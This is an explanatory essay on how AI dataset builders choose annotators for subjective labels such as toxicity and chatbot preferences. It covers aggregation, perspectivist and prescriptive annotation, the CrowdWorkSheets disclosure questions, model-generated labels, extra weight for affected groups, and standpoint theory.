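# Choosing who labels AI training data: whose judgement counts, whose is screened out, and selection by demographics

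## How labels are made and what a dataset builder must decide about people

Data annotation means attaching human judgements to text, images or other material so that a machine learning system can learn to reproduce them. The people who do this are annotators (also called raters or labellers), and all the annotators who label one dataset make up its annotator pool. The dataset builder is the researcher or company that designs the task, picks the annotators and decides how to use their labels. Developers use annotation to train filters for abusive comments and to tune chatbots on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It usually matters little who labels whether a photograph contains a face, but people disagree more about whether a comment is hateful or an answer is helpful, so the choice of annotators for those questions partly determines what the system learns.

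### From a comment to a training label

Building a toxicity filter requires comments and a definition of toxicity. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues released labels for nearly 2 million comments from online discussions, a dataset known as Civil Comments. They defined toxicity as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness that would make someone want to leave the conversation. Up to ten annotators labelled a typical comment, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023).

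Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, collected new labels for 25,500 of these comments. An outside company recruited English-speaking Americans aged 18 to 35. Candidates worked through 50 screening questions, saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong, and had to keep their accuracy at 75% or above. The company then sorted them into three pools by how they described themselves: African American, LGBTQ, or neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment as very toxic, toxic, unsure or not toxic.

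One comment read "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five annotators in the "neither" pool rated it toxic, but none of the five LGBTQ annotators did.

A model usually trains on one label per comment, so the builder has to combine several ratings into one. This is called aggregation, and builders mostly do it by majority vote or averaging. Goyal and colleagues used the share of annotators who chose "toxic" or "very toxic", which gives the family comment 0.8 from one pool and 0 from the other. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Civil Comments, stores the same kind of fraction with each comment, along with the number of annotators. For a public competition, it counted every comment at 0.5 or above as toxic. Under that rule, the family comment is toxic for one pool and not toxic for the other, and a three-to-two split produces the same label as a unanimous vote. Training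 then adjusts the model until it can predict the label from the text.

The family comment is an extreme case, one of the 100 on which the pools differed most. Across the whole set, the differences between pools were small. The average ratings of the LGBTQ and "neither" pools differed by at least one point on about one comment in eight, and some of those gaps must be due to chance because each pool gave only five ratings per comment.

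### From a pair of answers to a chatbot

Chatbot developers rely on preference data, records of which of two or more answers a person judged better. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply suggests turning to their faith for support, and the other says that healing takes time. An annotator picks one. In the notation of *Users as Annotators* (2025), the record holds the prompt, the two answers and a label that is 1 if the first answer is better and 0 if the second is.

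*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers then use the preference data. They start with a language model that can already answer users' questions. They train a second model, the reward model, on the data to score any answer, then adjust the language model by trial and error to produce answers that score well. This is now one of several stages in training a chatbot, and it mainly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure. For problems with checkable answers, developers can reward correctness directly.

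The reward model gives an answer *y* to a question *q* a score *R(q, y)*. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) sets out the usual link between scores and choices:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(q, a) − R(q, b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores for two replies predict an even split among annotators. If two thirds of annotators prefer the secular reply for the grieving user, the best-fitting scores put that reply ahead by ln 2, or about 0.69. The next stage of training then pushes the chatbot towards the secular reply, including for users who would have wanted the other. Fitting a single scoring function to everyone's choices therefore has much the same effect as holding a vote on the prompt.

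Datasets often don't show how much people disagreed. Zhang and colleagues compared their dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones that had only one annotator per prompt. In one of these, 115 people made all 169,352 comparisons. For Community Alignment, they collected choices from at least ten people on each of 2,582 prompts. They hired annotators through a labelling platform, paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education, and gave them all training and attention tests.

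Annotators disagree even after careful preparation. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI screened annotators, wrote detailed instructions and answered questions in a shared chat room, and the annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. People also disagree with their own earlier judgements. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, and in 75 comparisons they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. That is a small sample, but *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also reports many pairs on which trained annotators could not confidently choose. A dataset builder therefore cannot assume that two people who disagree hold different values.

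The choice of annotators also matters less if the answers they choose between are all alike, because even a diverse pool cannot pick an answer it is not shown. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four replies from 21 language models in the usual way. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a reply that leaned towards traditional values, which include religious ones.

### One true label, or several

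Majority voting assumes that each comment has one correct label. According to *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), researchers in most earlier work on toxicity made this assumption and hoped that the majority would find the label. On this view, annotators make errors that cancel out, and disagreement is a sign of a confusing task or a poor annotator.

In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) object that this reasoning confuses two meanings of "bias": the statistical sense, in which an annotator's labels lie far from the average, and the ordinary sense of prejudice. A member of the group under discussion may differ from the average because they understand the comment better, in which case the average may reflect prejudice. This could be true of the LGBTQ annotators who saw no toxicity in a relative's fear.

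The alternative is perspectivism, which treats disagreement between annotators as information to keep. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) proposed it as a replacement for datasets with a single "gold standard" label, for medical decisions as well as matters of taste. Perspectivists publish disaggregated datasets, which keep each annotator's label, and test models against individual labels, as *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) explains.

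Combining people's judgements can remove some of their views, as a recent OpenAI dataset shows. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four chatbot answers to each contested question and to rate criteria for a good answer. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was that the answer should avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was that it should include the relevant Islamic context. The full version of the dataset keeps both. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per question, chiefly the highest rated, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views in their pool. The pool itself was limited, since every participant had to read English and about a third lived in the United States, according to OpenAI's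 *Collective alignment* (2025).

Perspectivism makes quality control harder because a builder can no longer identify careless annotators by their disagreement with others. One substitute is to include control items, whose right labels the builder regards as beyond dispute. Keeping individual labels also doesn't guarantee that a model will learn equally well from everyone. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found that perspectivist methods still do better on annotators who tend to agree with others.

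The meaning of disagreement between annotators depends partly on their instructions. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply the builder's written rules and set their own opinions aside, so disagreement suggests that a rule is unclear or that someone has misapplied it. In descriptive annotation, the builder asks for the annotators' own judgement, and disagreement may be what the builder wanted to learn about. Fleisig and colleagues, who take this distinction from Röttger and colleagues, observe that many real tasks mix the two.

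### CrowdWorkSheets and its six questions

If labels depend on who gives them, people who use a dataset need to know how its builder chose the annotators. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) lists questions for builders to publish answers to. They cover the wording of the task, the choice of annotators, the platform, the analysis of the labels and the upkeep of the dataset.

Many dataset builders hire through crowdwork platforms, websites where people do small tasks for pay. These platforms often present their workers as interchangeable, an idea that Díaz and colleagues, most of them at Google, trace back to factory piecework. Builders also tend to pick workers by quality scores alone. Díaz and colleagues object to this because social position and experience shape how people apply what they know. In one study they cite, Chicago residents with community ties and graduate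 students of social work labelled Twitter images from gang-involved youth for signs of a path to violence. The students' labels differed significantly from the residents', even though the students had trained for the task. Expertise can also cause errors. Medical experts were more likely than lay annotators to mark a medical relation as stated in a text when it was not, because they already knew it to be true.

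Neither example depends on gender, race or age, and Díaz and colleagues acknowledge that relevant experience does not always follow demographic lines. But they add that a pool nobody has designed is also skewed. According to figures they cite, women make up over 60% of crowdworkers in the United States, while in most of the world the majority are men.

On selecting annotators, they ask the builder six questions, here in paraphrase:

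1. Do certain perspectives deserve privilege, and how did the builder seek them out?
2. Would certain perspectives be harmful to include, and how did the builder screen them out?
3. Did the builder use sociodemographic characteristics, such as gender or age, to select annotators, and by what process?
4. What aggregated sociodemographic statistics does the builder have about the pool?
5. Does the builder have reason to believe that annotators' characteristics affected their labels?
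6. Which communities might a model trained on the dataset affect, and does the pool represent them?

An affected community can include people who don't use the model, such as those whose posts a filter removes, even if they have never heard of the filter. Díaz and colleagues don't prescribe how to assemble a pool of labellers, because they see several valid ways to do it.

### The hypothetical tweet dataset

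Díaz and colleagues illustrate the questions with an invented dataset builder and invented results. The builder has 20,000 English-language tweets and wants to release them, labelled on a four-point toxicity scale, for academic research on content moderation. The builder gives annotators descriptive instructions, leaving the definition of toxicity somewhat open and telling them to expect a variety of readings.

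The builder gives priority to people who have experienced online harassment or who have identities that harassers often target, and finds them with screening questions. "Direct experience" is deliberately broad and includes victims of personal harassment, forum moderators, and anyone else who has felt personally affected by harmful content, so some people in the pool may never have been targets themselves.

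The research team aims to exclude the perspectives of people who take part in hateful online communities. It picks several tweets that it agrees are unambiguously toxic and drops every annotator who does not label them toxic. This method, screening by control item, is indirect because it checks a few labels rather than the worldview behind them. It also fits poorly with instructions that ask for personal judgement, because the team has already decided the correct labels for these tweets.

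The builder then aims for a rough gender balance and for at least 10% of annotators to be over 65. The builder has no quota for race or ethnicity, because a common threshold would be hard to set for annotators who live in several regions. Even so, screening for harassment yields a larger share of women and people of colour than the platform has overall.

The builder expects annotators who have experienced harassment to call more tweets toxic, and a survey of 17,280 people supports this. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues found that people who had been harassed were more likely to flag a random comment as toxic, as were people who identify as LGBTQ+. But the LGBTQ annotators in the study by Goyal and colleagues were more lenient about the family comment, so a pool of annotators can be stricter on average and still rate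 comments as non-toxic when outsiders misread them.

When considering which communities are affected, the builder reasons that moderation affects a wide range of people but toxic language harms some far more than others, and therefore recruits labelers from the more vulnerable groups. Another builder could take the same question to mean that labelers should represent everyone who posts online, and would need a different pool of labelers.

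Annotators earn $6.25 for a batch of 40 tweets that should take at most 15 minutes, a rate of $25 an hour. Each batch contains five checks: one instruction to give a particular answer, two repeated tweets, and two tweets the team has already labelled. The builder discards any batch with two or more failed checks, which removes 12% of the data. Agreement among the remaining labels is low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The builder does not attribute this to poor work, because many demographic groups agree closely among themselves and differ from the majority. The release contains every individual response with broad demographic categories attached, and no aggregated labels. Researchers who download the data decide how to aggregate it, and those who take a plain majority vote will lose the differences between groups.

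### From "democratic" to "expert-driven" labelling

Fleisig and colleagues place choices like these on a range from "democratic", where every annotator's label has equal weight, to "expert-driven", where the builder consults only the people who know the subject best. Labels that need medical knowledge belong near the expert end, while labels about a community's norms should draw on the views of all its members. Fleisig and colleagues count lived experience, the knowledge gained by being in the situation, as a kind of expertise. By that standard, the hypothetical tweet dataset lies well towards the expert end, although its annotators need no credentials.

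Whom a builder should recruit depends on their position on the range. A builder who wants a population's opinion needs a representative sample of it, and one who wants expertise should assign each item to people with the relevant knowledge. Between the two, a builder can recruit extra members of groups that would otherwise be scarce. Fleisig and colleagues ask above all that builders choose their position openly, because builders who use majority voting by default are also choosing one.

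Toxicity has no agreed place on the range, since it concerns both common norms and harms that their targets may see more clearly than others do. The same is true of many chatbot answers. Five views on picking annotators compete here, though a builder can combine them, as the hypothetical one does:

- Builders should write fixed rules and train annotators to apply them, so that it matters little who the annotators are.
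- The people whom a model is most likely to harm should have more say over its labels than everyone else.
- The pool should mirror the population that will live with the model.
- Builders should work with individuals, because membership of a demographic group is too poor a guide to how a person will judge.
- Builders should keep out perspectives that they judge harmful to the dataset, even if this narrows the pool.

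## The view that annotators should apply the builder's rules

Supporters of prescriptive annotation want the builder to decide what counts as hateful, harmful or correct, write the decision down and train annotators to follow it. Annotators would then work like social media moderators, who apply the company's written policy whether or not they agree with it. If the training succeeds, annotators with different backgrounds will give the same label, so the builder can choose them for their skill and ignore their backgrounds.

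The term "prescriptive annotation" comes from Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They contrast it with descriptive annotation, which surveys annotators' own beliefs, and consider neither approach better in general. They criticize builders who don't choose between the two, because the resulting labels neither survey people's beliefs properly nor apply one belief consistently. They thought most datasets in language research at the time had been built without making this choice.

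### The case for written rules

The main argument is that the rules carry the authority of an author who can be held to account for them, whether they are a platform's policy or a medical standard for grading scans. A company training a filter to enforce its policy needs labels that follow that policy rather than annotators' feelings about each post, even where people reasonably disagree about what the policy should be.

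Written rules also let outsiders see what a model is supposed to do. They can dispute a clause and ask for a change, which they can't easily do with the unstated opinions of several hundred crowdworkers. But this only works if the builder publishes the rules. Facebook's moderators worked from 300 pages of guidelines, which a whistleblower shared in March 2021.

Quality control is easier too, because disagreement between annotators points to a mistake or an unclear rule, and the builder can fix both. Prescriptive annotation can also be cheaper. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a builder who wants to represent a population's beliefs about each item needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators from that population. In one study they cite, researchers collected toxicity ratings from 641 people for only 15 items.

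A good rule can sometimes make it unnecessary to select annotators carefully. For the comment about fear for gay relatives, a guideline stating that sympathy for a threatened group is not toxic might have led Goyal and colleagues' pools to the same answer. The builder would then need one person who knew to write that guideline, rather than a whole pool with the relevant experience. But the people most likely to see the need for the guideline are those who could label the comment without it.

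### How much detail the rules need

Röttger and colleagues tested whether instructions can make annotators agree. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 Twitter posts to label as hateful or not hateful, varying only the instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
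| Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, using a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa corrects for the agreement that people would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The figures for the group that gave personal opinions imply chance agreement of about 67%, so the group's actual agreement was only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect. Agreement in the group with detailed guidelines was nearly four fifths of the way.

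The group with the short definition is the most relevant to existing datasets. Its members were told to apply a standard, but they agreed with each other no more than people who gave their own opinions did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. The one-sentence definition of toxicity in Civil Comments is closer to the short definition than to the detailed guidelines, so who the annotators are probably still matters when a builder supplies a definition like that.

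The experiment measured how much annotators agreed, not whether their labels were right. Annotators can agree just as much when they follow a bad guideline as when they follow a good one.

### What builders have said about their annotators

Researchers at Meta have published answers to the CrowdWorkSheets questions for several computer vision projects. The earliest is Segment Anything, a 2023 model that outlines the objects in an image. The team employed 130 full-time annotators, all based in Kenya, and chose them for their experience with similar work. It did not select by demographics and identified no harmful perspectives. It also did not believe that the annotators' characteristics had meaningfully affected the labels. Annotators had a day of training and about a week of practice tasks, then received weekly feedback.

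That belief is plausible for outlines of objects, although the team acknowledged that outlining involves some judgement, since one annotator may treat a pair of boots as one object and another as two. The team's answer about affected communities is weaker. When asked whether the annotator pool represents them, it pointed to the geographic diversity of the images.

The answers for SAM 2, the 2024 version for video, have a similar gap. Meta again chose experienced annotators without regard to demographics. When asked whether the annotators' characteristics might have affected the labels, the team cited only statistics about the people who had filmed the videos, among whom it had encouraged diversity.

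With SAM 3, users can type a phrase and the model outlines everything in the image that fits it. This time Meta's team conceded that annotators' characteristics "may have some impact", because words differ in meaning between regions and the same concept can look different from place to place. It also acknowledged that its annotators, who were based in Asia-Pacific, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, did not represent every community that would use the model. The team's position probably changed because the task did, since deciding whether an object fits a phrase takes knowledge of how people use words, as well as the care and practice needed to trace its edge.

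Most of the team's remedies were still prescriptive. Annotators needed good English. They researched unfamiliar concepts and rejected any task they were still unsure about. The team updated the guidelines whenever a new kind of difficult case appeared. For one set of test images, however, it kept three annotators' answers separate so that researchers could see where interpretations differed.

FACET, also from Meta, is a set of 31,702 images for testing whether vision models work equally well for people who differ in apparent age, gender and skin tone. Its builders defined harmful perspectives as those of annotators with a clear bias, and relied on training to screen them out. They labelled a set of practice examples themselves and admitted only annotators who matched their labels often enough. They reasoned that an annotator with a consistent bias would probably fail.

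This method can catch only a bias that the research team does not share, and only if the practice examples reveal it. The most common training mistake the team reported was drawing boxes that included objects people were holding, such as guitars, which had nothing to do with prejudice. For skin tone, the team instead widened the pool by relaxing the English requirement and translating the instructions into Spanish. It then released three annotators' ratings for each person because it thought a spread of ratings described perceived skin tone better than a single value.

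The same questions matter more for language models, because people use words differently and disagree about what is offensive. Volunteers supplied some of the training data for Aya, a multilingual model from Cohere For AI, a research group at Cohere. *Aya Dataset* (2024) lists 2,007 contributors from 110 countries. According to *Aya Model* (2024), the team recruited annotators by language, kept no formal record of their demographics and did not believe that these had affected the data.

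*Global MMLU* (2024), which describes a multilingual exam for language models, gives the same answer and some reasons for it. The team trusted its annotators, who cared about the project and had worked diligently and accurately. But the annotators' backgrounds could still affect their work, since two careful people can read a sentence differently. The Aya team itself recognised this when it wrote instructions to make the model refuse harmful requests, noting that ideas of what is toxic depend on culture.

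Builders of other datasets have been more cautious. For *GENDIS* (2026), three nationals each from India, Kenya and Nigeria labelled YouTube comments about gender from their own country. The researchers accepted that background may affect how annotators read ambiguous comments, but said that with only three annotators per country they could not attribute disagreements to any particular trait.

Choosing people for their language skills can also mean choosing them by identity. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of how language researchers described their annotators between 2018 and 2025, sometimes infers language skill from ethnicity. Its coding rules count annotators as native speakers if a paper reports an ethnicity that matches the language of the task.

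### Objections to relying on rules

In a study published in 2023, Kapania and colleagues surveyed 44 AI practitioners and interviewed 16. They found that practitioners often understood why diversity among annotators might matter, but rarely designed their datasets to allow for it and tended to treat the resulting differences as noise. The beliefs stated in the Meta and Aya answers may therefore come more from the field's habits than from evidence.

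A defender of written rules can reply that "noise" is sometimes the right word. If a company wants its policy applied, a label that departs from the policy is an error, whatever experience led the annotator to choose it. This holds only where the policy is detailed enough to settle the case. A team that expects demographics to have no effect under its guidelines should still check, for example by having several groups label the same items and comparing the results.

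Guidelines always have gaps, and annotators fill them with their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues point out that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. They also cite work by Sap and colleagues in which special instructions reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not eliminate it. They therefore advise builders to recruit annotators with diverse backgrounds and experiences even for prescriptive tasks. Selecting annotators this way guards against the failure of the rules, but a builder who does so can no longer claim that only skill matters.

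Another objection is that people's judgements about whether something breaks a rule differ from their reports of the facts on which the rule depends. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a policy on dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers collected labels for 2,000 images or texts, with 20 crowdworkers labelling each item under each of two conditions.

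In the factual condition, crowdworkers saw no rule and only said whether each of three features was present. If a person marked any of them, the researchers recorded a violation. In the other condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then gave their reasons. Balagopalan and colleagues call the factual labels "descriptive", but Röttger and colleagues use the word differently.

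Judging the rule directly produced fewer violations than labelling only the features, so judging a violation involves more than spotting features. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 for clothing and comments. For 11 of the 12 features, people judging violations were also less likely to say the feature was present. The gap was widest for disputed items. Among meals on which the factual labels were already divided, about 63% received significantly different labels under the two conditions.

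Factual labels and judgements of violations may have differed because the people who saw the rule had more context, and so had a better idea of what terms such as "high skin exposure" meant. To test this, Balagopalan and colleagues told another group that the clothes were for an office or school, and gave similar context for the other codes, but the difference remained.

Models trained on factual labels also predicted more violations than people found, for all four codes. This reduced accuracy at least as much as some problems that engineers usually worry about, such as having too little data. The researchers strongly suspect that developers routinely use factual labels to build systems that judge violations, and they name Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity detector, as an example.

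The finding counts against one way of writing rules, in which the builder breaks a policy into factual questions and uses software to combine the answers. It counts less against prescriptive annotation as a whole, because a builder can instead show annotators the rule and ask whether an item breaks it. A strict defender might say that the factual labels apply the code as written and that the people who judged violations were lenient. But a community may want its judges to be somewhat lenient, and a builder cannot learn from the text of a rule how much leniency to allow.

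### From general annotators to specialists

Developers now need labels that many general annotators cannot give, such as whether a legal argument is sound or a treatment plan is safe. In September 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, laid off about 500 people from its annotation team, according to Business Insider. The company was cutting back on general annotators and said it would expand its team of specialists in fields including science, finance and medicine tenfold.

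Many specialists also write the rules. OpenAI had 262 physicians write scoring criteria for individual conversations in HealthBench, a 2025 test of chatbots' answers to medical questions. A criterion might award points for advising emergency care or deduct them for recommending an unsafe dose, and a language model checks each answer against the criteria. Developers can also use such criteria in training, by rewarding a model for answers that score well.

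Having experts write the scoring criteria fits the prescriptive view, since the builder chooses them for their knowledge and publishes or records the standard they set. It also gives each person more influence, because a physician's criterion affects every answer scored under it, while a crowdworker's label affects only one item. Professional knowledge doesn't settle every question in a medical conversation, though. Physicians can say how likely a treatment is to work, but patients may have different views on how hard a chatbot should press someone who has decided to refuse it.

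### Labels from models that follow a specification

Once the rules are detailed enough, a builder can give them to a model instead of a person. In *NormGym* (2026), seven AI agents tried to work out unstated social norms. To measure how accurate each agent's beliefs were at every step, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol compare 70,000 statements of belief with written descriptions of the norms and score them from 1 to 7. Thirty people checked a sample and generally agreed with the scores, but they had already seen the model's score and explanation, which may have swayed them.

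*The Culture Within* (2026) reports a smaller but more demanding check. Two models judged whether answers followed a documented cultural norm, and three people labelled 65 of the answers without seeing the models' verdicts. The people agreed with each model about 86% of the time, and when they disagreed, the model was usually stricter. People accepted 59% of the answers they labelled, while the models accepted about 49%. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that people were lenient when they judged violations directly. If the pattern is general, replacing people with models would make the same written rule stricter in practice.

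High overall agreement can also hide failures on rare cases. The Aya team gave GPT-4 a definition of a harmful response and compared its labels with people's ratings in English, Arabic and Hindi. They agreed on 88% to 97% of responses. But a version of Aya with safety training produced few harmful answers, so a judge could score well by calling nearly everything harmless. On that version's English answers, GPT-4's accuracy was 97%, but its F1 score for the harmful ones was only 0.33. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4 rarely labelled a harmless answer harmful, but it missed some harmful ones. Current models are much more capable, but a builder would still need to check the rare cases separately.

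*NormWorlds-CF* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that labels from a language model carry the model's own biases about norms. The researchers avoided this by writing rules in a formal language and having a conventional program work out the right answer, so no annotator, human or artificial, has any discretion. This works because they invented the worlds the rules apply to and could list every relevant fact, which isn't possible for real comments and medical conversations.

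Often a model proposes a label and a person corrects it. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, had 18 people mark events in surveillance-style videos as normal or abnormal, with model suggestions for half of the videos. The suggestions cut the average time per video from 190 seconds to 146 and made annotators agree more. Most of the added agreement seemed to be about when events began and ended, since the variety of labels barely changed. The study was a small pilot, and Gutiérrez and colleagues warn that suggestions could still make a dataset look cleaner by suppressing real disagreement.

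Builders also still measure the models against people. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), researchers trained software to predict when a model's score could be trusted, and defined a good score as one close to a human expert's. Whoever picks those experts therefore decides which model judgements count as reliable.

Prescriptive annotation thus moves the choice of whose judgement counts to an earlier stage. The builder relies on the policy staff, physicians or researchers who write the rules, label the practice examples and settle the difficult cases. Röttger and colleagues warn that this process can disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in it. The six CrowdWorkSheets questions about selection concern annotators, so a builder could answer them fully without revealing who wrote the guidelines.

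## The view that affected people's judgement should count for more

A majority vote gives a small group little influence over labels for comments about that group. If two of ten annotators are Muslim and both think an anti-Muslim comment is hateful, the other eight can outvote them. Some researchers therefore want to give affected people's labels extra weight.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) gives two reasons for counting affected people's judgement more. A statement that demeans a group affects its members most, and they probably also have the most relevant experience of the harms the group faces. The first reason is about fairness and the second is about knowledge. They often support the same choice of annotators, but they rest on different assumptions and sometimes lead to different choices.

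### Knowledge and fairness

The argument from knowledge is that affected people have relevant expertise. Díaz and colleagues compare lived experience to the professional experience that qualifies a doctor to label medical images. Their example is online sexual harassment, which women experience more often than men do. Among people who have experienced online abuse, women are also more likely to identify it as abuse. If affected people know more, their labels should be more accurate wherever outsiders tend to miss or misread something. But the argument gives no reason to consult them about matters their experience hasn't taught them about, and an outsider who has learned the same things could label the data equally well.

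The argument from fairness is that people harmed by a filter's mistakes have a claim to influence what it removes, even if they understand the comments no better than anyone else. Some of them lose posts they were entitled to publish, and others receive abuse that the filter should have removed. Everyone affected has this claim, so a builder can't satisfy it by consulting one well-informed person.

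If a program could predict an affected group's ratings perfectly, a builder who only wanted the group's knowledge would no longer need to ask its members. But a builder who thought they were entitled to a say would still have to ask them, just as an accurate opinion poll doesn't remove the need for an election.

Neither argument settles how much extra weight to give. Suppose each affected annotator's label counts *w* times as much as anyone else's, and that the two Muslim annotators call the comment toxic while the other eight do not:

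weighted share calling the comment toxic = 2*w* / (2*w* + 8)

With equal weights the share is 0.2. It reaches 0.5, the threshold in Jigsaw's competition, when *w* is 4. A builder who picked a weight of 3 would train a model on the opposite label from one who picked 5. Under the argument from knowledge, the weight would depend on how much more often affected people are right, but a builder can measure that only against an independent standard of correctness, which rarely exists for hate speech.

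### Standpoint theory

The most developed version of the argument from knowledge comes from feminist philosophy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, the sociologist Dorothy Smith, the political philosopher Nancy Hartsock and others adapted the Marxist idea of the standpoint of the proletariat, which holds that workers are better placed than owners to understand how capitalism works. In her 1983 essay *The Feminist Standpoint*, Hartsock started from the division of labour between the sexes. She argued that women's work, both in providing for their households and as mothers, made their lives systematically different from men's, and that this was a basis for beginning to construct a feminist standpoint. Women would have to construct it, so they did not have it simply by being women.

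Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, apply the theory to annotation and other work on AI. They list three claims that standpoint theorists generally share:

- What people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation (the situated knowledge thesis).
- People achieve a standpoint by reflecting together on oppression and resisting it (the achievement thesis). It consists of concepts, skills and habits of attention.
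- People who have achieved a marginalised group's standpoint often know more about certain subjects than people who have not (the epistemic advantage thesis).

The philosopher Briana Toole states the situated knowledge thesis more exactly. In her version, whether someone is in a position to know certain propositions depends on some "nonepistemic" social facts about that person, meaning facts such as class or race that are not about the person's evidence or reasoning. The thesis covers only certain propositions, so everyone could still be equally able to tell whether a photograph contains a face.

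Fazelpour and Fleisher illustrate the epistemic advantage thesis with the phrase "Strong Black Woman". A Black woman in the United States who has achieved the relevant standpoint may recognise it as a harmful stereotype, while an annotator without that standpoint could easily label it as a compliment.

Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, doubts that anyone who has advocated standpoint theory as a theory of knowledge has believed that all women think alike or that oppressed people automatically know better, though critics often take the theory to imply these things. Wylie writes that Hartsock and Smith were appalled to find readers treating their Marxist arguments as claims about women's essential nature. Donna Haraway writes in *Situated Knowledges* (1988) that "only partial perspective promises objective vision". On that account, an affected annotator also sees only part of the picture,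 though it may be the part that the majority misses.

The achievement thesis matters most to a dataset builder. A screening question about race or religion identifies people in a certain social position, but the theory doesn't predict that everyone in that position will notice what others miss. The theory also allows outsiders to achieve a standpoint, provided they take part in inquiry with members of the group.

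A builder can accept a more modest theory instead. Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that feminist empiricists attribute much of the same advantage to differences in evidence. Someone who has received hundreds of abusive messages but never discussed oppression with anyone has still seen more examples of abuse than someone who has received none.

### Activists and crowdworkers

In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Waseem compared labels from feminist and antiracist activists with those from crowdworkers. The activists labelled 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither, and could skip any they were unsure about. Crowdworkers then labelled the same tweets.

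Fleisig and colleagues report that crowdworkers, who were less experienced, were more likely than activists to label something hate speech. This is possibly because crowdworkers reacted to offensive words, while activists were better at telling an attack from a joke or a quotation. Díaz and colleagues add that including the activists' perspectives produced better-aligned models.

The data contain much less evidence about racism than about sexism. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021), in *Whose Opinions Matter?*, recovered 6,361 of the tweets and combined all the annotators' labels by majority vote. This labelled only 100 tweets as racist, compared with 810 as sexist. Agreement was also lower for racism (kappa 0.23) than for sexism (0.58).

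### Chicago residents and social work students

Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, compared the Chicago residents and social work students whom Díaz and colleagues mention. They were building a system to detect aggression and loss in tweets by young people involved with gangs. A local violence prevention organisation chose two African American annotators for them, a man from the community in his early twenties and a woman in her late twenties who did outreach for the organisation. The two students were women, one African American and one white.

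All four labelled 1,851 tweets that contained images. The students first learned about local gangs and their rivalries, spent a week observing 20 Twitter users, and received corrections to their labels on 100 practice posts. The researchers gave the Chicago annotators no definition of aggression because they wanted to learn one from them.

| Annotator | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
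| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Chicago annotator 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Chicago annotator 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

The percentages are the share of tweets to which each person gave a label. The two groups differed consistently only on aggression. In about 95% of their disagreements over it, the Chicago annotators saw aggression and the students did not.

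Many of these disagreements involved hand gestures. The groups disagreed about aggression on 19% of all tweets but on about 42% of those showing a gesture. In interviews, the Chicago annotators explained that "throwing up" a gang's sign shows affiliation, while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect. Neither student was significantly more likely to see aggression in a tweet when it showed a gesture. Patton and colleagues infer that adding annotators without local knowledge would probably not have revealed that gestures mattered.

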